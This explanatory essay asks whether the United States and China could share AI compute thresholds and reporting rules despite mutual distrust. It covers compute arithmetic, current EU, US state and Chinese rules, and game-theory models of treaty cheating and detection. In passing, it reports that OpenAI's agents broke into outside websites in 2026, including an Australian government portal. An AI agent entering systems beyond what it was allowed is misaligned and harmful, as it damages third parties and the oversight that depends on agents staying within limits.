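# Can the United States and China share AI compute thresholds and reporting rules without trusting each other?

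## What are compute thresholds and reporting regimes, and what would sharing them mean?

A compute threshold is an amount of computing power above which a developer who trains an artificial intelligence (AI) model takes on a legal or agreed duty. In laws that use a threshold, the duty is mostly to inform a regulator or the public. A reporting regime is the wider set of rules on who must report what about models, computing clusters or incidents, to whom, and how soon. Many proposals for international agreements on advanced AI also start from a compute threshold. Since most of the strongest models come from the United States and China, an agreement that left out either country would miss much of what it was meant to cover.

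People disagree about whether the two countries can share such rules. The standard objection in the United States is that China would sign and then not comply, so a common threshold would bind only American companies. Chinese officials are also suspicious, according to Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser. He said in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that they naturally take American proposals to limit a capability for a trap. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), written from Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that practical cooperation should go on alongside the competition. The two governments have since taken one small step, a bilateral channel for AI incidents that the White House announced on 25 September 2026, according to the Khaleej Times' *US, China to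 set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places. People also use "compute" to mean a chip's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, compares total operations to the distance a car has travelled and operations per second to the car's speed. In an example from Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations if it runs for a week.

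For large language models there is a shortcut that needs only two facts about the model:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the numerical values the model adjusts as it learns) and D is the number of training tokens (the words and word fragments in its training text). The formula multiplies by six because, for each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, one multiplication and one addition, and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use the same formula to calculate that training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Training a model with one trillion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens would take 10^26 FLOP.

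The formula fits dense networks, which use every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, and N should count only that fraction. An outsider who knows only the total size of such a model will overestimate its compute, perhaps by a lot.

One can also start from the hardware. The Commission's method multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, by their peak speed, and by their utilisation, the share of peak speed that they reach in practice. The H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, has a peak of 989 trillion operations a second. At about 40% utilisation that leaves 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, and a run of 10^26 FLOP then works out as follows:

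- 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours
- 100 days = 8.64 × 10^6 seconds
- (2.5 × 10^11) ÷ (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 29,000 chips for 100 days

With half as many chips, the run would take 200 days. A run of 10^25 FLOP would need only about 2,900 chips for 100 days. The number of chips also depends a good deal on utilisation. At 50%, the figure in the Commission's worked examples, the larger run would need about 23,400 chips. A foreign government has to guess the utilisation, which the developer can read from its logs.

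A threshold also needs a rule for what counts toward the total. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), California's law counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower data), reinforcement learning (training by scoring the model's attempts at a task) or other material modification. The European Commission also counts some of the compute used to prepare data. If a developer has a model generate 100 private training samples and keeps the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. The Commission excludes safety evaluations, failed experiments and the compute that went into a "parent" model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one (distillation).

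Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the first and largest training run. They argue that the evidence linking compute to performance covers only pre-training, and that fine-tuning usually added around 1% to the total and rarely more than about 14%. Those figures date from 2024, and reinforcement learning has since become a large undertaking, so the case for excluding it is now weaker. The United States and China would need to agree on which training to count as well as on the number, because both could write 10^26 into law and still disagree about whether the same model exceeds it.

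### Why regulators chose compute

Lawmakers probably rely on compute thresholds mainly because developers can estimate compute before they train a model. They have to reserve chips months ahead, so they know roughly how much compute a run will take, whereas nobody can test what a model can do until it exists. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) gives this as the main reason and describes compute as an easy but imperfect way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance.

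The hardware also makes compute easier to regulate. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares compute with the other technical inputs to AI, data and algorithms, which are easy to copy and hard to keep from anyone. A large training run needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power. A seller can refuse to supply the chips, and a handful of companies dominate several key steps in making them. The expense also keeps the rules from applying to people who do not need them, such as a university group or a small company that cannot afford 69 million chip-hours.

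Compute is also loosely linked to capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and how well it predicts its data, and better prediction tends to come with broader ability. But Heim and Koessler accept that some high-compute models may be harmless while some low-compute ones are dangerous, and they cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. More efficient algorithms also lower the compute that a given capability requires, which weakens any fixed threshold over time. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that capability is an imperfect proxy for risk, and that compute is an even less direct one.

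Most scholars who defend compute thresholds therefore defend them for a limited purpose. Heim and Koessler call the threshold an initial filter. Regulators should use it to choose which models to examine, then decide what to do next based on tests of the models themselves. Pistillo and colleagues agree and want a mechanism for updating the threshold.

Compute thresholds also suit rivals because testing a model requires access to it, and neither government is likely to give the other access to its best models. Sastry and colleagues claim that computing power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified", but this holds most clearly for a company that cooperates with its own regulator. It may not hold for a state that wants to hide a data centre from another state.

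### Reporting thresholds and compute caps

A reporting threshold requires a developer to inform someone but lets it continue training, while a compute cap forbids training above a set amount. The two are easy to confuse because they use the same unit and possibly the same number, but they place very different obligations on a country that accepts them.

Sastry and colleagues list reporting and compute caps as separate tools. Reports from developers and cloud companies, and an international registry of AI chips, are meant to make AI development visible. The paper classes caps as enforcement, and one way to impose them would be to physically limit the connections between chips so that nobody could link enough for a very large training run.

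The consequences of a badly chosen number also differ. If a reporting threshold is too low, developers file paperwork on some harmless models; if it is too high, a regulator learns about a dangerous model late. A cap that is too low stops useful work, and one that is too high lets a dangerous model through with apparent legal approval. For similar reasons, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* advises against basing high-stakes decisions directly on compute. A cap does that, so it needs a much stronger justification than a reporting duty. None of the laws described below sets a cap.

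### The rules as they stand

The most relevant rules are those of the European Union, two American states and China, and a U.S. executive order that is no longer in force.

| Rule | Trigger | Main duties | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks | In application since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
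| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Publish a safety framework (large developers), report incidents | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Report incidents | Enacted; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations | Notify the federal government of training, share safety test results | Revoked on 20 January 2025 |
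| China's generative AI measures | A public service that can sway opinion or mobilise people | Security assessment, algorithm filing | In force since August 2023 |

Under Article 51(2) of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "systemic risk." Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. In its guidelines, the Commission asks providers to estimate compute before the main training run begins, so a provider may have to notify it before training starts. The notice gives the compute to two significant figures and explains how the provider estimated it. To rebut the presumption, the provider must prove that its model falls short of the most advanced ones, and it can't rely on its safety measures to do so. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold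 as having systemic risk.

The Act covers any provider that places a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. American and Chinese developers who sell there are therefore already subject to the same threshold and regulator, without any agreement between their governments. A model that a company uses only internally, or releases only in its home country, can fall outside the Act.

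The European Commission has begun enforcing the EU AI Act's rules for model providers. It gained the power to fine them on 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* reports that the amending regulation of July 2026 mainly postponed duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and left the core requirements unchanged. On 29 August, the Commission's AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information, some of them about safety and security, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

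The EU's 10^25 threshold looks dated. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. At the growth rate Heim and Koessler gave in 2024, a fourfold increase in training compute every year, the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds amounts to only about 20 months of growth.

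President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 was the closest US equivalent to the European model. According to Heim and Koessler, companies had to tell the federal government about ongoing or planned work on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, describe how they protected the model's weights (its learned parameters) from theft, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The order also required reports on computing clusters above a set capacity. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

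No federal compute threshold has replaced it. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, describes two federal moves in June 2026. An executive order asked agencies to design a voluntary scheme that would give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before its release. Two members of Congress, one from each party, published a discussion draft with a threshold comparable to the 10^26 that other countries use.

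At the state level, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) became law on 29 September 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes its two tiers. Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer", and one with annual revenue above $500 million is a "large frontier developer" with heavier duties. Large developers must publish a document that explains, among other things, how they define and assess the point at which a model could cause a catastrophe. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) expects the definitions to change every year. A California State Assembly analysis from before the bill passed describes a weaker process, in which the state's Department of Technology may advise the legislature to redefine which companies the law covers.

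The threshold in California's law determines who must publish and who must report incidents. The law does not require notice before a training run begins. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and, according to GCSP, allows about 72 hours to report a serious incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Mondaq reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Federal action could displace both laws. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, President Trump told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a national framework that would override many of them, according to Mondaq's *Winter AI Wrap*. The law firm Steptoe notes that SB 53 allows for possible federal standards. An American negotiator who offered Beijing a common threshold today would have no federal rule to cite, only state laws that the negotiator's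 own government may try to override.

China's generative AI rules depend on public use rather than training compute. Under Article 17 of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, a provider must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm if its service has "public opinion attributes" or the capacity to mobilise society. The measures exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A company could therefore train a model with 10^27 FLOP for its own use without doing either under these rules, while a much smaller public chatbot would need both.

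There are signs of Chinese interest in using compute to decide which AI models face stricter rules. In March 2024, a group of Chinese scholars published a draft AI law that would apply stricter rules to foundation models above a certain level of compute, parameters or use, as Pistillo and colleagues note. GCSP adds that a framework from TC260, China's technical committee for cybersecurity standards, has a special tier for advanced systems near 10^26 FLOP. This is thin evidence that Beijing would put such a number into binding law, because the draft is an academic proposal, the framework is guidance, and GCSP's piece advocates an international agreement. To share a threshold, the United States would need a new federal reporting duty, and China would need a new trigger that applies before a model reaches the public.

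### Five degrees of coordination

"Sharing" a threshold can mean several things. From the weakest arrangement to the strongest, they are:

1. Parallel national rules. Each government sets its own threshold and reporting duties, and the other learns only what becomes public.
2. Incident notification. Each government warns the other about serious accidents or attacks that involve AI.
3. Exchanged declarations. Each government gives the other a list of its large training runs and computing clusters, and neither can inspect.
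4. Verified declarations. The governments exchange the same lists and can check them by means that do not depend on the other's word, which is what verification means.
5. Verified caps. Both governments forbid training above an agreed amount, and each can check that the other obeys.

Any arrangement short of a verified treaty counts as partial coordination. The incident channel of September 2026 is a form of incident notification. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to report to each other.

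Exchanging declarations would take more preparation. The European notice could serve as a template, with an estimate in FLOP, a method and a date, but its margin of error would cause trouble between rivals. The European Commission accepts an error of 30% in either direction, so a run declared at anywhere from about 7.7 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP could actually be above or below a 10^26 threshold. A regulator can settle such a case by asking the company for more detail, but a foreign ministry would have to judge whether the discrepancy was an honest estimation error.

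A list of clusters is easier to draw up than a list of training runs, but it doesn't show what the clusters are used for, because the same cluster can train a new model or run an existing one for millions of customers. Sastry and colleagues also warn that compute reporting can leak strategic and commercial secrets, and the danger is greater when a competitor reads the reports.

The case for such exchanges is that governments that lack information about a rival make worst-case assumptions, which means they plan as if the rival had the most dangerous capability or intention that the evidence leaves possible. Suppose American analysts know that a Chinese company has 100,000 H100-class chips but not how they are being used. On the arithmetic above, those chips could complete a run of about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, and a cautious planner will assume that they are doing so. If the analysts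 had good reason to believe that most of the chips were serving customers, the planner would assume a smaller run, which would reduce some of the pressure to race.

A confidence-building measure is a step meant to reduce the risk of conflict through misunderstanding, such as a notification, a data exchange or a hotline. It need not restrict what anyone builds. VOA reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, sees the new US–China dialogue as this kind of measure, though he thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the current relationship allows.

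The objection that the rival will cheat is more serious for some arrangements than for others. Under parallel national rules, neither side has made the other a promise it could break. The remaining objection is that one country's companies must do paperwork and make disclosures that their competitors abroad do not. Under incident notification, the most likely breach is that one government fails to report an incident. That leaves the other roughly where it would have been without the channel, unless it has come to rely on it. Exchanging declarations exposes an honest government more, because it gives up true information and may get a false list in return.

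Verified declarations depend almost entirely on whether the checks can detect a cluster or training run that someone has tried to hide. The objection is strongest against verified caps, because a state that complies gives up models it could have built, while a rival that secretly trains one gains the capability the agreement was supposed to deny to both.

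## Why expect a rival to break a shared threshold?

Suppose the United States and China agree that neither will train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP. One can expect cheating even if neither government is unusually dishonest, because the country that broke the cap might gain a lead that the other could never close. This could happen if a model above the cap sped up weapons research, cyberattacks or the development of still better models.

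A violation would be hard to see from outside the data centre and hard to reverse. About 290,000 H100-class chips could finish a training run of 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, so if the other country took six months to work out what was happening, the model would already be finished. Closing the data centre would not eliminate the model, because its owner could have copied the file to other sites.

Open societies are also at a disadvantage because their violations are harder to hide. An American company that broke the cap would have to keep the secret from its own staff, reporters, courts and Congress, while a Chinese company would face less of this scrutiny. There is some evidence for this difference. After OpenAI's agents hacked into outside websites in 2026, other labs disclosed similar incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026). By contrast, Anthropic's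 *2028* (2026) notes that only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. A government that expects its own violations to be exposed but not its rival's will suspect that a shared rule constrains only itself.

A company could also cheat without its government's approval, even if that government had sincerely promised to comply. Local officials who value the jobs and prestige the company brings might help it.

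### American doubts about China

American politicians mostly talk about falling behind China. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down. The next day President Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to stay ahead because "whoever wins AI, wins," according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium, saying "China will overlap us." Both men accepted the need for some safeguards, as ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports, but neither was willing to risk the American lead for them.

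These remarks mix two worries and don't mention cheating. One is that China would keep training after the Americans stopped, which is the non-compliance objection. The other is that China would catch up even if it complied, since a country below a cap can still climb to it. Better verification would address only the first.

Trump still opposed working with China on AI safety after he met President Xi Jinping in late September. On 2 October 2026, The Star ran the headline *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve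 humans, Bessent says*.

Anthropic makes a more detailed case in a paper published on 14 May 2026. It argues that tighter chip controls could secure a US lead of 12 to 24 months over Chinese labs by 2028. Anthropic supports safety talks with China but expects them to go best when the United States has a large advantage. It argues that if the two countries were level, companies on both sides would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and accuses them of copying American models, so it has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends. But it does not oppose all agreements. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for negotiations with "authoritarian powers" such as China, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

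The Anthropic paper contains evidence that a sceptic would use, though it does not discuss cheating on a treaty. American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The paper also cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. The first case is an alleged crime under American law, while the second exploited a gap in the controls, which covered chip sales but not remote access. The Commerce Department moved to restrict such access only on 16 November. Neither case shows Beijing breaking a commitment, because China never agreed to these controls, but both suggest that Chinese companies would look hard for ways around a cap.

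Some analysts distrust Beijing more generally. Harding (2026), in *Predictability Without Breakthrough*, a Heritage Foundation paper on the May 2026 Trump–Xi summit, calls it ironic that China asks both sides to honour their words while it engages in industrial espionage and seizes islands. He is writing about trade and Taiwan rather than compute thresholds, and spying on a rival is different from breaking an agreement with it. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says that China's military wants AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. ("SI", short for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) If he is right, the Chinese military would have a reason to resist a cap, although it could perhaps get much of that speed from models below the cap.

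### Chinese doubts about the United States

A Chinese official could make nearly the same argument about Washington and support it with published American statements, which is perhaps why Sullivan found that his counterparts saw American proposals as a trap. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches capable humans at most cognitive tasks. Amodei wrote the same year that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority." *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes that phrase and observes that such arguments give China and Russia clear reason to worry about their security.

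Compute thresholds may look especially suspicious to Beijing. Paul Triolo's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, in The Cairo Review, traces American chip controls to the same idea behind the thresholds, that governments can steer AI by controlling hardware. Triolo says the idea's early proponents worried about the misuse of AI in general, but by 2022 the focus had shifted to China. That October, the United States imposed its first sweeping chip controls without other countries' agreement. Nvidia then designed a chip, the H20, to comply with the limits, and in April 2025 Washington banned that too. A Chinese negotiator might well conclude that any threshold the two countries agreed on would last only until Washington wanted a different one. Triolo is an American consultant, so this is his reading of Chinese interests, not a statement from Beijing.

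American AI rules have also been short-lived. Executive Order 14110 lasted about 15 months. The clearest recent promise between the two leaders is that humans will always take part in major military decisions that use AI. According to VOA, this promise does not appear in any written statement from their November talks. It is known from Bessent's interview with CNBC.

Americans worry mostly about secret violations, whereas China also has reason to worry that a future American president will openly abandon an agreement or reinterpret it. Inspectors can help with secret violations, but they can't stop a president from withdrawing. A free press wouldn't necessarily reassure Beijing about a classified American project either, since the Manhattan Project stayed out of the newspapers until the government announced it.

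### A two-player game

A simple game shows how much of the objection depends on detection and how much on the value of winning. Each country either restrains itself by staying below the cap or races. Each cell lists the United States' payoff first and China's second, and higher numbers are better.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| United States races | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

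If China shows restraint, the United States gets 5 by racing and 4 by showing restraint too. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by showing restraint. Racing is therefore the dominant strategy for the United States, because it pays more whatever China does, and the same is true for China. Both countries race and get 2, although both would prefer the 4 they would get if they both showed restraint. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it is the simplest form of the non-compliance objection.

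Now suppose that there is a probability d of catching a cheat in time, after which both countries race and get 2. A country that cheats on a restrained rival can then expect:

5 × (1 − d) + 2 × d = 5 − 3d

Honest restraint still yields 4, so cheating stops being worthwhile when 5 − 3d is less than 4, or when d is above one third. Detection can therefore be far from certain and still deter cheating, but it has to come before the training run finishes, which is a demanding condition.

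Detection also protects the honest side, because a country that catches its rival in time gets 2 and not 0. Let p be the probability that the rival restrains. Restraint then has an expected payoff of 4p + 2d(1 − p), while racing has an expected payoff of (5 − 3d)p + 2(1 − p). Restraint is better when p is greater than 2(1 − d) ÷ (1 + d), which gives these results:

| Chance of timely detection | Payoff from cheating on a restrained rival | How likely the rival must be to restrain |
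|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 | No probability is high enough |
| 40% | 3.8 | More than 86% |
| 50% | 3.5 | More than 67% |
| 80% | 2.6 | More than 22% |

With a 40% chance of detection, a country no longer benefits from cheating on an honest rival, but it will still race if it has serious doubts about its rival.

The game also changes if winning is worth less. A government might value winning less if it thought a hurried victory could leave it with a system it couldn't control. If the payoff from racing alone in the original table falls from 5 to 3, with no detection, restraint is the better choice when 4p is greater than 3p + 2(1 − p). This means the rival must be more than two-thirds likely to restrain. Racing is no longer dominant, and each country's best choice is to do what it expects the other to do. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. It has two stable outcomes, mutual restraint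 and mutual racing. Adding a one-in-three chance of timely detection lowers the required likelihood that the rival will restrain to a little over one-half.

I chose none of these payoffs from data, and nobody could.

The order of the payoffs matters more than their exact size, although the one-third and two-thirds thresholds depend on both. The game also leaves out false alarms. If two honest countries faced a 10% chance of a mistaken accusation that led both to race, the expected payoff from restraint would be 3.8, and detection would have to succeed more than 40% of the time to deter cheating.

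The game leaves out other factors that could make cooperation more or less likely. Governments deal with each other for years and can punish a violation later, which usually favours cooperation, although a decisive victory might leave the loser no chance to respond. A government that catches the other cheating might attack a data centre instead of joining the race. In the game, each country is also a single decision-maker, nobody else can build advanced AI, and both sides have the same chances of winning.

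Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop the assumption of equal chances. Their model, which has not been peer reviewed, has a leader and a laggard, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on expert surveys. Both countries pause if they fear catastrophe enough, and both race if they are nearly level and fear it less. Under some conditions, the leader pauses because it has the most to lose from haste, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake. American critics expect similar behavior from China, but in the model it results from being in second place, so the United States would face the same temptation if it were behind. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions for a stable moratorium currently look limited, though they think rising concern about loss of control is widening them.

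### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that the usual reasons for racing to build artificial superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) are reasons not to race. They accept, for the sake of argument, that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. They also assume that governments understand this and care most about survival. The advantage would be decisive only if the jump in capability came too fast for others to keep up and was enough to defeat nuclear deterrence, the threat of retaliation that keeps nuclear powers from attacking each other.

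On those assumptions, a nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was complete. The racing country could escape this danger if the rival didn't understand the stakes, but Katzke and Futerman think that contradicts the assumptions. It could also escape if the project stayed secret, which they think is unlikely at the necessary scale. Finally, the rival might not attack if it thought it could win, but then the race would be close and the racing country's victory far from assured.

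Even a country that got that far might lose control of a system strong enough to defeat a superpower's military. If it kept control, the few people controlling the system would hold overwhelming power over their fellow citizens, which would undermine the democracy the race was meant to defend. Katzke and Futerman conclude that racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint, so the two countries face a trust dilemma. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for restraining alone. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, but the intended order is clear from the text.) With those numbers, restraint is the better choice if the probability that the rival restrains is more than one-ninth, so verification could be far from perfect.

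The argument is strong against a deliberate sprint to superintelligence, but it applies less well to a compute threshold. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP covers ordinary commercial models, which nobody expects to defeat a nuclear deterrent. Katzke and Futerman themselves think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. Their case supports a cap high enough to catch only a superintelligence project, provided someone can say how much compute such a project would need.

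Whether a rival breaks a shared threshold also depends on what its leaders believe. In one example, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of disaster, and that holding back carries a 20% risk that China will build it with equally bad results. A government that cares only about survival would build it. If it thought the risk from holding back was below 10%, it would hold back. Information about the rival could therefore matter as much as information about the technology.

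Some people accept the danger and still want to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would let the United States use part of it to work on safety and then negotiate from strength. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that he seems to assume that China would not strike first, and that the United States could then either intimidate China into accepting its terms or disarm it with tolerable losses. They also doubt that an administration seeking dominance would use its lead for safety. Aschenbrenner's plan has the advantage over a treaty that it doesn't require anyone to trust China, but it does require great confidence about how China would behave while losing the race.

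### Which game do the governments think they are in?

Trump's public remarks fit the prisoner's dilemma. He describes a contest with one winner and dismisses the main reason to value victory less, calling the idea that robots will take over the world "a hoax" on 14 September. American policy fits the dilemma less consistently. The administration lets Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under licence, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that Washington has not fully committed to a race. Bessent also presented the understanding on human control of military AI as separate from the competition, so the administration evidently thinks some dangers are worth managing jointly.

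It is harder to say what Beijing thinks. Those who believe it is racing can point to Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, who announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. According to Roussel and colleagues, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, used his announcement to argue that a unilateral moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. Anthropic says that Beijing has spent tens of billions of dollars on AI and semiconductors, and that China's military already buys commercial models, including DeepSeek's, to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

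The opposing evidence concerns diffusion, the spread of AI through the economy. Anthropic itself describes China's "AI+" initiative as a push to integrate AI into industry and the state. Triolo says that the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian, have few or no military links, and concentrate on civilian applications. His description is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account of military purchases, although a civilian company can sell to an army without building its models for one. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and little in China's public conduct to suggest that it is trying to reach superintelligence first.

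Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, goes further in his 2026 chapter *The most dangerous fiction*. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors." They add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, some of which may believe the story while others inflate the threat. But a claim can serve someone's interests and still be true. Wu's roadmap is Chinese, and Rendall and colleagues also cite an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence.

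Much of this evidence can be read in more than one way. Bessent says that China has ordered few H200s while it tries to build its own chip industry. A country in a sprint would presumably buy every chip it could get, but a country preparing for a long contest might accept a delay to escape dependence on American suppliers. China's focus on diffusion may likewise be a choice, or it may be a response to its labs' shortage of chips. The agreement in September to use the term "super intelligence," which CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) attributes to the White House, is weak evidence because the administration uses the term for all AI.

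On balance, the evidence suggests that the Chinese government puts adoption first, while some Chinese companies have frontier ambitions. It doesn't show a state-led sprint to AGI. A government with those priorities would gain less from breaking a high cap than the first version of the game assumes, since it could do most of what it wants without exceeding the cap. But priorities can change faster than treaties, particularly if Chinese leaders come to believe that the Americans are sprinting. Triolo warns that American talk of a race could start one, as do Rendall and colleagues.

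### Caps and incident reports

Under a compute cap, a country that complies while its rival cheats gets 0 in the game. Much less is at stake in incident notification. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports the September arrangement, which doesn't limit anyone's training. A government that hides an incident avoids embarrassment and perhaps protects some technical details, but it doesn't gain a more powerful model. Some incidents are also hard to hide. When an AI agent breaks into a foreign computer system, as OpenAI's did with an Australian government portal, the victim may find out on its own.

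The same kind of arithmetic illustrates why a country has less to gain from hiding an incident than from breaking the cap. Suppose that mutual notification is worth 3 to each side and mutual silence 2, that a country which stays silent while the other reports gets 3.1, and that the one which reports alone gets 1.9. Each country still does better by staying silent, whatever the other does, but only by 0.1. If discovery of a hidden incident ends the arrangement and returns both countries to 2, silence becomes worse than reporting once the chance of discovery exceeds one in eleven, compared with one in three for breaking the cap. These numbers are also invented, but it is hard to think of realistic ones that would make a concealed accident as valuable as a secret superintelligence.

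Notification can still go wrong, because a report may expose a weakness that the other side exploits. A shared reporting threshold is riskier, but even a country deceived by a false declaration is still free to train AI models.

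## Does the gap in computing power make a common threshold one-sided?

A shared threshold could favour one country even if both obeyed it. The United States has several times as much AI computing power as China, so American developers would probably reach any given threshold sooner and more often. A reporting threshold would therefore place more reporting duties on American companies. A compute cap could favour either country, depending on its level and how long it lasted.

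### The size of the gap

In May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China had 15%, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. (GPUs are the chips that do most AI computing.) ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has the computing power of about 2.8 million Nvidia H100 GPUs, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. That is roughly an eighth of the world's supply. The estimate includes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent through the cloud, and both are hard to count.

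Rented chips are probably the largest unknown. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates the amount at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper bound is three times ChinaTalk's estimate for all Chinese compute. Estimates of China's share also depend on what they measure. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts the share at 11%, but it measures electrical power and relies on a database of who owns the chips. An American-owned chip in Malaysia counts as American there even if a Chinese company rents it.

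China is unlikely to close the gap soon with its own chips. According to an analysis that Anthropic cites, Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. But the gap between the two countries' largest projects could be smaller than the gap between the countries, because no single company has more than a fraction of American chips. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* describes a scenario in which China pools two-thirds of its compute, or 10% of the world's total, in one national project. The leading American company would have 15–20%, at most twice as much, even though the United States as a whole would have five times as much compute as China.

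### What the models used

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, is a useful if dated example because its developer published both numbers that the compute formula needs. It has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about 30 times below 10^26.

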